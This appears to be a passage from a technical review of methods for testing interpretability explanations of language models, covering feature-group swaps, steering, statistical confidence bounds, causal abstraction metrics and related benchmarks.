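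A second control tests whether the labelled groups work only because they contain influential features. It takes the most influential features from each graph, regardless of label, until their total influence matches that of the labelled groups. The hit rates were:

| Domain | Labelled groups | Matched random | Influence-matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
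| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups score highest in every comparison, though for paintings their lead over the influence-matched control could be chance (p = 0.23). That control covered only 56 of the 90 swaps, and on those the labelled groups scored 16.1%.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For US capitals, the paper reports a success rate of 0.7% when taking the best of three random sets for each swap, but 4.6% for single random sets. The best of three can't do worse than the average single set. For products, the labelled groups' success rate is 50.0% in a paired comparison instead of 41.7%. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking. Even if the three random sets always succeeded on different swaps, their combined rate for US capitals would be at most 3 × 4.6 = 13.8%.

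### What the best-of-seven scoring adds

The labelled groups had more chances than the controls. Their score for each swap is the best result from seven variants, while the random score is the best of three sets and the influence-matched score comes from a single set. All of them had the search over strengths. Birardi and Paulo also report the labelled groups' hit rates with less selection:

| Domain | All three groups, default strength | All three groups, strength search | One variant for the whole domain | Best variant per swap, strength search |
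| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US capitals | 31.4% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 25.8% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 18.9% |

The choice of which groups to change affects the result more than the search over strengths. For books, changing the book and author groups gave a hit rate of 66.7%, but also changing the character group reduced it to 5.6%. Someone who ran only the three-group version would have concluded that the book and author groups hardly worked.

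The fairest comparison with the influence-matched control uses the second column of figures, because the labelled groups and the control then each have one set of features per swap and a search over strengths. The match is rough, because the influence budget comes from the winning variant. The labelled groups still lead clearly for US capitals (43.1% against 4.2%) and products (25.8% against 1.1%). The lead is smaller for books, at about 14 hits against 4, and is only four percentage points for paintings.

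An early mistake in the study shows how much the choice of variant can matter. In swaps towards Dallas, Birardi and Paulo first used the automatic labels to divide the influence control's features into variants. Sets of the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features then succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of source states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% when each set had to work as a whole. The labels may have helped to pick out the right features, or having seven attempts instead of one may have raised the success rate. A control with shuffled labels favours the first explanation, because it also had seven variants and a strength search but succeeded for none of the 49 states. However, its features carried less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled ones.

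Choosing a variant on some swaps and testing it on others would avoid the problem. The column for one variant per domain comes close to this, since a single choice among seven can't inflate a rate over 2,450 swaps by much. So for US capitals, 43.6% is a better estimate than 72.8% of how often a researcher would succeed on a new pair of cities with only one attempt.

Amplifying the "Say (Austin)" features should produce "Austin" whether or not the model ever identifies the state, so changing only the intermediate group is a more direct test of the claim that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Swaps of the intermediate group succeeded 63.3% of the time for books, 24.1% for US capitals, 9.1% for products and 1.1% for paintings. The evidence for a usable intermediate variable is therefore strong for books, moderate for US capitals and weak for products and paintings.

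### Strengths outside the normal range

With M = 20, the intervention adds twenty times a feature's recorded contribution, which can put the model in a state that no text would produce. A failure may then be due to this disruption rather than a wrong label. In one swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, the model's first output was a fragment of computer code, but the swap succeeded at M = 5. Most successes in the strength search occurred near M = 2.4 or M = 6.9. Raising M to between 50 and 200 on 80 near misses produced no new successes.

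The hits should also be interpreted cautiously. Even the best variant raised the target's logit and lowered the original answer's at the first generated token in only 34.9% of swaps between US states. In many of the other swaps, both logits fell, but the target's fell less. The scoring was also generous. One swap between paintings counted as a hit for "Claude", although its probability reached only about 6% and the original answer, "Georges", remained much more likely.

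Some failed interventions show how a group's label is wrong. Amplifying the "Kansas" group made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital, so the group seems to represent Kansas cities in general. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the company group for Oculus, the model produced the product name "Rift" instead of the founder's name. A judge who read only the groups' descriptions would probably find both coherent.

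The large differences between domains have several possible causes. A painter's first name, such as Claude or Pablo, has many meanings unrelated to painting, and the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. The graphs for paintings also have the highest share of error nodes, 17%, so the features leave out more of the computation. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. All four domains consist of two-step factual questions in English, put to one small model.

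### Human and automatic groups for Dallas

To compare their groups with the five human-made ones for the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo used Dallas as the target of every swap and the other 49 states as sources. The suppressed groups always came from the automatic method, so only the amplified groups differed:

| Amplified features | Source states redirected to Austin | Average features amplified | Median strength after search |
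| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 | 4.1 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Human features, shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 | – |

A difference of two states is too small to favour either method. The human groups used about one twenty-fourth as many features and worked at strengths closer to the normal range. The extra features that gave the automatic graph its higher completeness and replacement scores therefore brought little advantage here. The human groups are better for controlling the answer with few changes, but the automatic groups succeed in about as many states, which is encouraging for anyone with thousands of graphs and no time to annotate them. However, the comparison covers only one human-made graph, and a state counted as a success if any of the seven variants worked.

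### Testing groups without a swap

Patel and colleagues tested the groups assigned to the intermediate step in their 100 questions about capitals. Setting such a group to zero made the correct answer less probable, and doubling it made the answer more probable, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. The paper's main text compares these results only with the unaltered model, not with random groups of the same size. The drop after setting a group to zero is weak evidence, because random sets often removed the answer in Gemma. The rise after doubling is more convincing, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to make a correct answer more probable. Neither result shows whether replacing the Texas group with the California group would produce "Sacramento".

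Arora and colleagues switched off the clusters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time. On the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a cluster labelled as producing the first token of a capital city, its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. These changes fit the labels. Most other clusters had little effect on the top answers, which is some evidence that not just any disturbance would produce the same changes. But those clusters may differ in size and layer from the ones that had an effect, so they don't replace a matched control.

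They also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give harmful medical advice. A judge model rated 28% of the unsteered responses as harmful. Switching off or doubling a single cluster moved the rate to anywhere between 0% and 90%, so a few dozen neurons or fewer can strongly affect this behaviour.

The labels were a less reliable guide to the direction of the effect. One cluster's label suggested that it steered the model towards safety, but switching it off eliminated the harmful answers. Switching off another cluster made harmful answers more common, and so did doubling it. Switching off a third also eliminated harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues think this cluster mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. With steering, up to 21% of responses were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The experiment is good evidence that the clusters influence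 the behaviour, but in several cases it is evidence against their labels.

### Whether more interpretable latents steer better

Researchers who want to steer a model often choose an SAE by its label scores. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. The set spanned three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity.

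The interpretability score was a judge model's accuracy on the detection task. For the steering score, they amplified a latent while the model answered an instruction. A judge then gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, and so does gibberish that keeps repeating it.

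To compare the two scores, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the one with better interpretability also steers better:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Kendall's τ has a corrected version, τ-b, that handles ties. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but slightly negative among those with about 520 or 820 active latents. Choosing an SAE by its label score is therefore better than choosing at random, but a direct steering test is much more informative.

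Much of the difference may arise because many latents hardly affect the output. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent once and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Selecting the latents with the largest changes at least doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Gemma-2-2B, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

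They also report that the correlation vanishes after this selection, at about −0.07. But this is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score itself. An SAE that steers well before selection has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the figure doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant for the best latents. The study tested single latents, and nobody has yet run a comparison of this size on groups.

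### How many interventions a claim needs

Most of these results are averages over a limited number of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a method for stating how far such an average can be from the true value. The researcher first has to specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The true value θ is the average score over all the inputs and interventions in the claim. If the researcher draws n runs independently and fixes n in advance, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the observed average differs from θ by no more than

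ε = √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for a margin of ε:

n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 738 runs. Halving the margin requires four times as many. With 49 runs, the margin is 19 points, far more than the difference between the 40 and 38 successes in the Dallas comparison. Asiaee recommends running both methods on the same inputs and interventions and analysing the differences between their scores, which usually vary less than the scores themselves.

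The formula no longer holds if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they seem good enough. At any one sample size, a 95% interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time. But an interval that is right after 100 runs may be wrong after 200, so each check is another chance to miss. With ten checks, the chance of at least one miss can be as high as 50%. Stopping when the results look favourable makes the published interval more likely to be a miss.

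Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which have at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true value, however often the researcher checks. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes and allows

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

at size n. These amounts add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The price is a wider margin: after 738 runs it is about 11 points instead of five.

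A second version is narrower when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the true average is not m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ (20 units when δ is 5%) is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which the capital reaches 20 units. In a test on GPT-2 Small, Asiaee copied the activations of 13 attention heads from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that this restored at least 90% of the original behaviour on average, while the simple method needed 1,875.

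Both methods guarantee only the average for the interventions that the researcher specified. Asiaee showed this by comparing a network that recognises handwritten digits with a reduced version that keeps half the units of one layer. Each test replaced the values of some of these units, in both networks, with values from another image. The two networks gave the same answer in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Amplification strength could matter in the same way, so a claim about swaps should state the strength along with the hit rate. Asiaee also points out that a narrow margin doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. For example, a precise hit rate for "Claude" would still include the swap in which "Georges" remained the stronger answer.

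Reporting the best of several variants also requires a correction. With seven variants, each interval has to use δ/7 instead of δ, which raises the number of runs needed for a five-point margin from 738 to 1,127 per variant. This correction applies when one variant is chosen for the whole domain. Choosing the best variant separately for each swap changes the claim from "this intervention works" to "at least one of seven interventions works".

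The runs must also be independent, which is a problem for swaps among a few items. The 90 book swaps involve only ten characters, each the target of nine swaps, so one bad group can cause nine failures. Among the US states, Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as targets, whatever the source. If the book swaps contained only as much information as ten independent runs, the margin would be 43 points instead of 14. Supporting a claim about fictional characters in general would therefore require more characters, since more swaps among the same ten would add little.

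## Tests on systems whose correct explanation is known

Nobody knows the full explanation of a language model's behaviour, so when an intervention contradicts a label, the fault could lie with either the label or the intervention. Researchers can check their tests on systems they already understand, such as an electronic circuit or a network programmed by hand. A useful test should accept the correct explanation of such a system and reject one containing a deliberate mistake. This requires an exact definition of a correct explanation, for which much of the research uses causal abstraction.

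### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction relates a detailed model M, such as a network with all its features, to a simpler model E, such as a diagram with a few variables and rules that connect them. There are three steps:

1. Assign every low-level variable either to exactly one high-level variable or to a set of omitted variables, which the explanation treats as irrelevant.
2. For each high-level variable X, choose a function τ that turns the values of its members into a value of X.
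3. Check that the two models respond to interventions in the same way.

For the third step, suppose someone sets X to the value x. In M, they have to set the members of X to some combination of values m that τ turns into x, and there may be many such combinations. The consistency condition is

E(set X to x) = τ(M(set the members of X to m)), for every m with τ(m) = x

On the right, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result. On the left, we summarise the intervention and then carry it out in the simple model. Both procedures must give the same result.

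Suppose a "Texas" group counts as on whenever the total activation of its features exceeds a threshold. Consistency then requires every way of exceeding it to have the effect the diagram predicts, whether one feature is strongly active or ten are weakly active.

A small example shows how a group can fail. A network has two yes-or-no features, a and b, and its output is a − b. Someone groups them into the variable a + b:

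| a | b | Group variable a + b | Output a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the group variable is 1, the output can be +1 or −1, so no rule that uses only the group variable can be right. (Arora and colleagues' rule against grouping neurons with opposing effects would keep a and b apart.)

Other measures can make this group look good. If all four rows are equally common, the output has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the group variable accounts for 1 bit of it. If b is never active without a, the third row doesn't occur in the data, and the rule "1 if the group variable is 1, otherwise 0" reproduces every output. In that case, only an intervention that sets a to 0 and b to 1 would reveal the mistake.

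### Interchange interventions

Testing every possible combination of values is rarely feasible in a neural network, so Geiger and colleagues developed a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), that uses only values from real inputs. An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. It copies the values of a group's members from the source run into the base run, and sets the matching variable in the explanation to its value for the source. IIA is the share of pairs on which the network and the explanation then give the same output. With the Dallas prompt as the base and the Oakland prompt as the source, copying the state variable should produce "Sacramento".

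Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that even a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee that an abstraction is correct. In one of their examples, a system computes m = 2x and returns m + 3, while a wrong explanation computes m = 3x and returns ⅔m + 3. Both return 2x + 3 for every input. If we copy m from a source with x = 4 into a base with x = 1, the system's m becomes 8 and the explanation's becomes 12, but both return 11. Every interchange succeeds because the explanation's second mistake cancels its first. Setting m to the same value in both reveals the difference. With m = 6, the system returns 9 and the explanation returns 7.

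IIA misses this because it compares only outputs, not intermediate values. It also doesn't intervene on the omitted variables, so it can't show whether they are irrelevant.

### Ten systems and their broken explanations

Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems from physics, biology and computing. For each, they wrote down an accepted explanation, constructed the maps by hand and added at least one broken version.

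| System | Detailed model | Explanation | One of the broken versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | Density too high for the ideal gas law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat, one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | No diffusion |
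| Heat, two dimensions | Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Ising model on a rigid lattice | Spins coupled twice as strongly |
| Transformer | States of a hand-programmed network | Program that ranks numbers | Reversed ranks |
| Gene network | Gene levels in six cells | Signal in one cell activates a gene in its neighbours | Wrong cells as neighbours |
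| Adder | Single wires | Two-bit addition | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| 6502 processor | Transistors | Gates or machine instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

The study tested more than thirty metrics from four families. Observational metrics, such as R² and the KL divergence, compare the outputs of the system and its explanation on ordinary inputs. Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational metrics include probes and scores that weigh compression against information about the output. Causal metrics compare the system and its explanation under interventions on their variables. The study rescaled all scores to run from 0 (no error) to 1, and counted a metric as good only if it gave a correct explanation at most 0.10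 and a broken one at least 0.15.

Many metrics failed because they didn't apply to most of the systems. Metrics that compare whole trajectories worked only on the predator-prey system. One metric tries every combination of inputs, so it can't be used on systems such as the gas, which have infinitely many. Two metrics that alter the explanation's parameters returned no score on most systems. Probes ran on systems like the gas and the magnet, but their results were uninformative because every sample had the same label, so the probe couldn't be wrong.

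The information-theoretic metrics gave bad scores to correct explanations because they respond to details of the distribution that have nothing to do with cause and effect. The functional metric that divides the output's variance among the inputs also gave correct explanations bad scores, although Méloux and colleagues warn that they used too few samples on several systems to judge it fairly. Some of the remaining metrics were usually right when they rejected an explanation, but they missed many broken ones. Causal abstraction metrics had the best AUROC and applied to the most systems.

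The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 came from results on the same benchmark, which could make some of the metrics look better than they are. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is better evidence for the ranking.

### Six errors that ordinary inputs don't reveal

Méloux and colleagues then built six small systems with errors that are invisible on ordinary inputs or appear only under particular interventions. The last three columns show whether each score distinguished the correct explanation from the broken one. Their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), appears with and without a test of the omitted variables.

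| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without omitted variables | Full CAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An omitted resource also affects the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
| Two omitted variables form a backup route to the output | No | No | Yes |
| A wrong intermediate value, corrected later | No | Yes | Yes |
| A variable with no effect appears as a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong rule for values that never occur naturally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
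| A variable that does affect the output appears to have no effect | No | Yes | Yes |

No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric consistently distinguished the versions, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose errors that leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. The experiments show that such errors are possible, but not how common they are in real explanations.

The IIA results for the last two rows are odd. By definition, IIA uses only values from real inputs, so it should not detect an error in values that never occur. In the last row, copying the variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so IIA should detect the error. These two results may therefore depend on how the researchers implemented the score.

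The backup route shows why an explanation's omissions need testing. The explanation states that x determines m and m determines y. The broken system computes

y = m or (a exclusive-or b)

where a and b are omitted variables that normally stay at 0. The part in brackets is then 0, and y equals m on every ordinary input. Interventions on x and m find nothing wrong either. But if someone sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0, y becomes 1 even when m is 0. Setting both to 1 has no effect, so the test has to change the omitted variables independently of each other.

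Nearly all the evidence for this part of the CAE comes from the first two rows of the table. In most of the ten larger systems, Méloux and colleagues left the omitted set empty, so the two versions of the CAE were the same test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the adder had any omitted variables.

### How the Causal Abstraction Error works

The CAE is the average disagreement between the two models over a random sample of interventions:

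CAE = average of D[E(set X to x), τ(M(set the members of X to m))]

D measures the difference between two results, for example as a squared error. In the top-down version, each round works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. For each of them, choose a random combination of low-level values that τ turns into the chosen value.
3. In some of the rounds, also add random noise to the omitted variables. The explanation treats these as irrelevant, so nothing changes in E.
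4. Run both models, summarise the outcome of M with τ, and record the difference.

A bottom-up version starts with random low-level values and uses τ to find the matching high-level ones.

When the group variable a + b is 1, the best prediction of the output is 0, halfway between +1 and −1. If the intervention sets the group variable to 0, 1 or 2 equally often, the squared errors are 0, 1 and 0, and the CAE is their mean, ⅓. The correct group variable, a − b, would have a CAE of zero.

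The score also shows how wrong an explanation is. At low density, the CAE was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and their attraction to each other. As Méloux and colleagues raised the density, the error of the ideal gas law grew first, and eventually both explanations failed almost completely. An explanation's validity can thus depend on the conditions under which it is tested.

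When an explanation has several levels, its total error is at most the sum of the errors between successive levels. If supernodes summarise features with a CAE of 0.02 and a diagram summarises the supernodes with a CAE of 0.05, the diagram's error relative to the features is at most 0.07. This bound holds when D is the total variation distance, and only if the interventions at the different levels match.

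In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to get a stable score and to tell broken explanations from correct ones. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisy. The number needed depends on how many cases a mistake affects, so 30 is not a general recommendation. Thirty independent interventions have a 96% chance of catching a mistake that affects one case in ten (1 − 0.9³⁰), but only a 3% chance of catching one that affects one case in a thousand.

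Méloux and colleagues confirmed this on hand-programmed transformers that rank between 2 and 15 numbers. Their wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest. With ℓ numbers, this happens in one case out of ℓ, and reliable detection took roughly 2.5ℓ interventions. For a given ℓ, the size of the network made no difference.

The detection experiments also compared repeated scores for a correct and a broken explanation. Someone testing a new explanation has no correct version to compare it with. With 30 runs, the confidence bound in the previous section gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points for a score between 0 and 1.

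### From small systems to language models

Failures on the benchmark are better evidence about language models than successes are. If a high R² can't rule out a wrong explanation of a three-variable system, there is no reason to expect it to do so for a network with billions of parameters. But a metric that works on small systems may still fail on large ones.

Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and it ranks three numbers between 1 and 5. Its programmers decided in advance where each variable would be. In a language model, researchers have to find both the variables and the maps, so a bad CAE could mean that either the explanation or the map is wrong.

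The test of omitted variables is also hard to apply. On the Dallas prompt, the human-made diagram leaves out 1,161 of the graph's 1,182 features. Adding random noise to all the omitted features would probably disrupt the answer even if the diagram described the main route correctly. The CAE would then reject nearly every short explanation of a language model. Replacing the omitted features with their values from other prompts would keep each within its normal range, but this would be a weaker test, and the benchmark provides no evidence on how well it works.

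Choosing random values for a group of features raises a similar difficulty. A voltage near 5 in the transistor circuit clearly counts as a 1, but nobody has defined which activations of a hundred features count as "Texas". A test may therefore fail only because the chosen values are unnatural, as with very strong amplification.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction has a deeper problem if researchers may choose any map they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, any circuit with the right outputs then counts as an implementation of the explanation, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises the result. In that case, a successful test provides no information about how the network works.

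For example, a network might copy two yes-or-no inputs into its first layer and compute their exclusive-or only in its last. Suppose someone claims that the first layer already contains a variable P for the answer. They put both copies into P's group and use exclusive-or as the function τ. Setting P to 1 means setting the copies to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the last layer returns 1 either way. Setting P to 0 likewise makes it return 0. The consistency condition holds perfectly, but only because τ performs the computation that the person attributed to the first layer.

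Méloux and colleagues accept that the CAE can't prevent this. They list three safeguards that make it harder: each low-level variable may belong to only one group, the test includes omitted variables, and it changes several variables at once. The exclusive-or example satisfies all three. Requiring τ to be linear would exclude it, because no linear function of the two copies gives their exclusive-or. But a network may really represent some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those.

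The problem is smaller for supernodes, where the value of a group is usually just the sum of its features' activity. Researchers can still choose which features to group, however, so if they select the best of many groupings, they should test it on new prompts.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation, without stating what it is or mapping either network to it. For each network, they create variants by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer.

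Researchers tested congruity on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so their outputs hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

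The method also gave plausible results for language models that complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Sun and Toneva needed those known circuits to decide which components they could change, so the method can't replace the search for a circuit.

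### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation holds

The gas laws fail at high density but are still good explanations at low density. An average score over both would hide this. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an explanation of a network holds:

1. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. They run interchange interventions on every pair of inputs, in both directions, and link the two inputs if both succeed.
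3. They search for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. This set is a bucket, and they can repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
4. They train a classifier to predict an input's bucket, and test it on new inputs.

Their first test used a GPT-2 model that they had trained to evaluate a logical formula:

output = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

Here o₁, o₂ and o₃ are simple facts about the prompt, such as whether two of its tokens are equal. The network could get the same answers by computing (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), so its outputs don't show which formula it uses.

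Li and colleagues started with an explanation that contained only the output variable. They searched the network with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in the activation space that behaves like a given variable under interchange interventions. One place in layer 7 had an IIA of about 0.78. In the main bucket for this place, o₁ and o₂ were almost never both true. When they are not both true, the output equals o₃, which suggests that the network stores only o₃ there.

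A calculation supports this. If the place contains only o₃, an interchange fails when o₁ and o₂ are both true in exactly one of the two inputs and o₃ is false in the source. If the three facts are independent and each is true half the time, the probability of failure is 2 × ¼ × ¾ × ½ ≈ 0.19, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A place with no effect on the output would score 0.53.

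The researchers therefore added "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier place in the network. The buckets there differed in whether o₁ was true, which split the new variable into its two parts. They concluded that the network uses the first formula. The failed test led to a better explanation, though it helped that the researchers knew the formula and could recognise what the buckets had in common.

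High accuracy inside a bucket can also be trivial. When o₁ and o₂ are both true, the output is always true, so interchanging o₃ between two such inputs can't produce a wrong answer. Li and colleagues report high accuracy in this bucket too, but it adds no support for the explanation.

They also applied the method to two language models with less tidy tasks. One of them, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, read ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and had to name the person who filled a certain container. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by the position of its sentence. Only 24% of the pairs had a link, but in the main bucket, the question mostly concerned one of the first three sentences or the last. A rule that selected these four positions gave 90% IIA on new prompts, and a classifier on SAE latents gave 98%. This confirms an earlier finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues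 that the position mechanism works at the edges of a list but not in the middle.

The other task concerned the language spoken in a city. Researchers had trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to represent the language separately from facts such as the continent, but its IIA was only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, both with an IIA of about 98%. But exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The analysis is still useful because it shows that exchanges between different languages mostly fail. Interpreting the accuracy within a bucket requires comparing it with the accuracy of leaving the network unchanged.

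### Groups that lose information

The consistency condition rejects a group if any two settings of its members have the same summary but different effects. Hardly any summary of a language model is likely to meet this condition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a weaker one that allows a summary to lose information. One of its examples is total cholesterol, which adds up a type that raises the risk of heart disease and a type that lowers it. Like a + b, the total has no single effect, but doctors may still want to use it.

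Their solution is to treat setting a high-level variable as a random choice among the matching low-level settings, weighted by how often each occurs in the given circumstances. They illustrate this with two cheap insurance plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under the first plan and 10% under the second. Among the cheap plans that company A offers, 80% are of the first kind, while at company B only 20% are. The effect of choosing "a cheap plan" is then:

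- at company A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% successful claims
- at company B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

If both companies are equally common, as the example specifies, the average is 50%. (The paper gives 59.6% because it weights the companies 70 to 30 in the final step.)

The simple model now needs an extra arrow from the company to the claim. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. Once we merge the two cheap plans, the company also affects the claim directly, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. An attribution graph with merged features could also need such arrows. If a prompt's topic influences which members of a group are active, the topic may help predict the output even when the group's value is known.

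Xia and Bareinboim prove that one can always construct a consistent model of this kind from a complete detailed model whose variables have finitely many values. Even a group of unrelated features has such a model, so its existence is not evidence that the group is well chosen. A group should instead be judged by how much uncertainty it adds, which is zero if it meets the strict condition. For example, if (1, 0) occurs three times as often as (0, 1), setting a + b to 1 gives an output of +1 with 75% probability and −1 with 25% probability, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

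The weights also make the explanation depend on the data. If the second cheap plan becomes more common, the effect of "a cheap plan" changes, even though both plans work as before. When a group is amplified far beyond its normal range, there may be no frequencies from which to calculate the weights.
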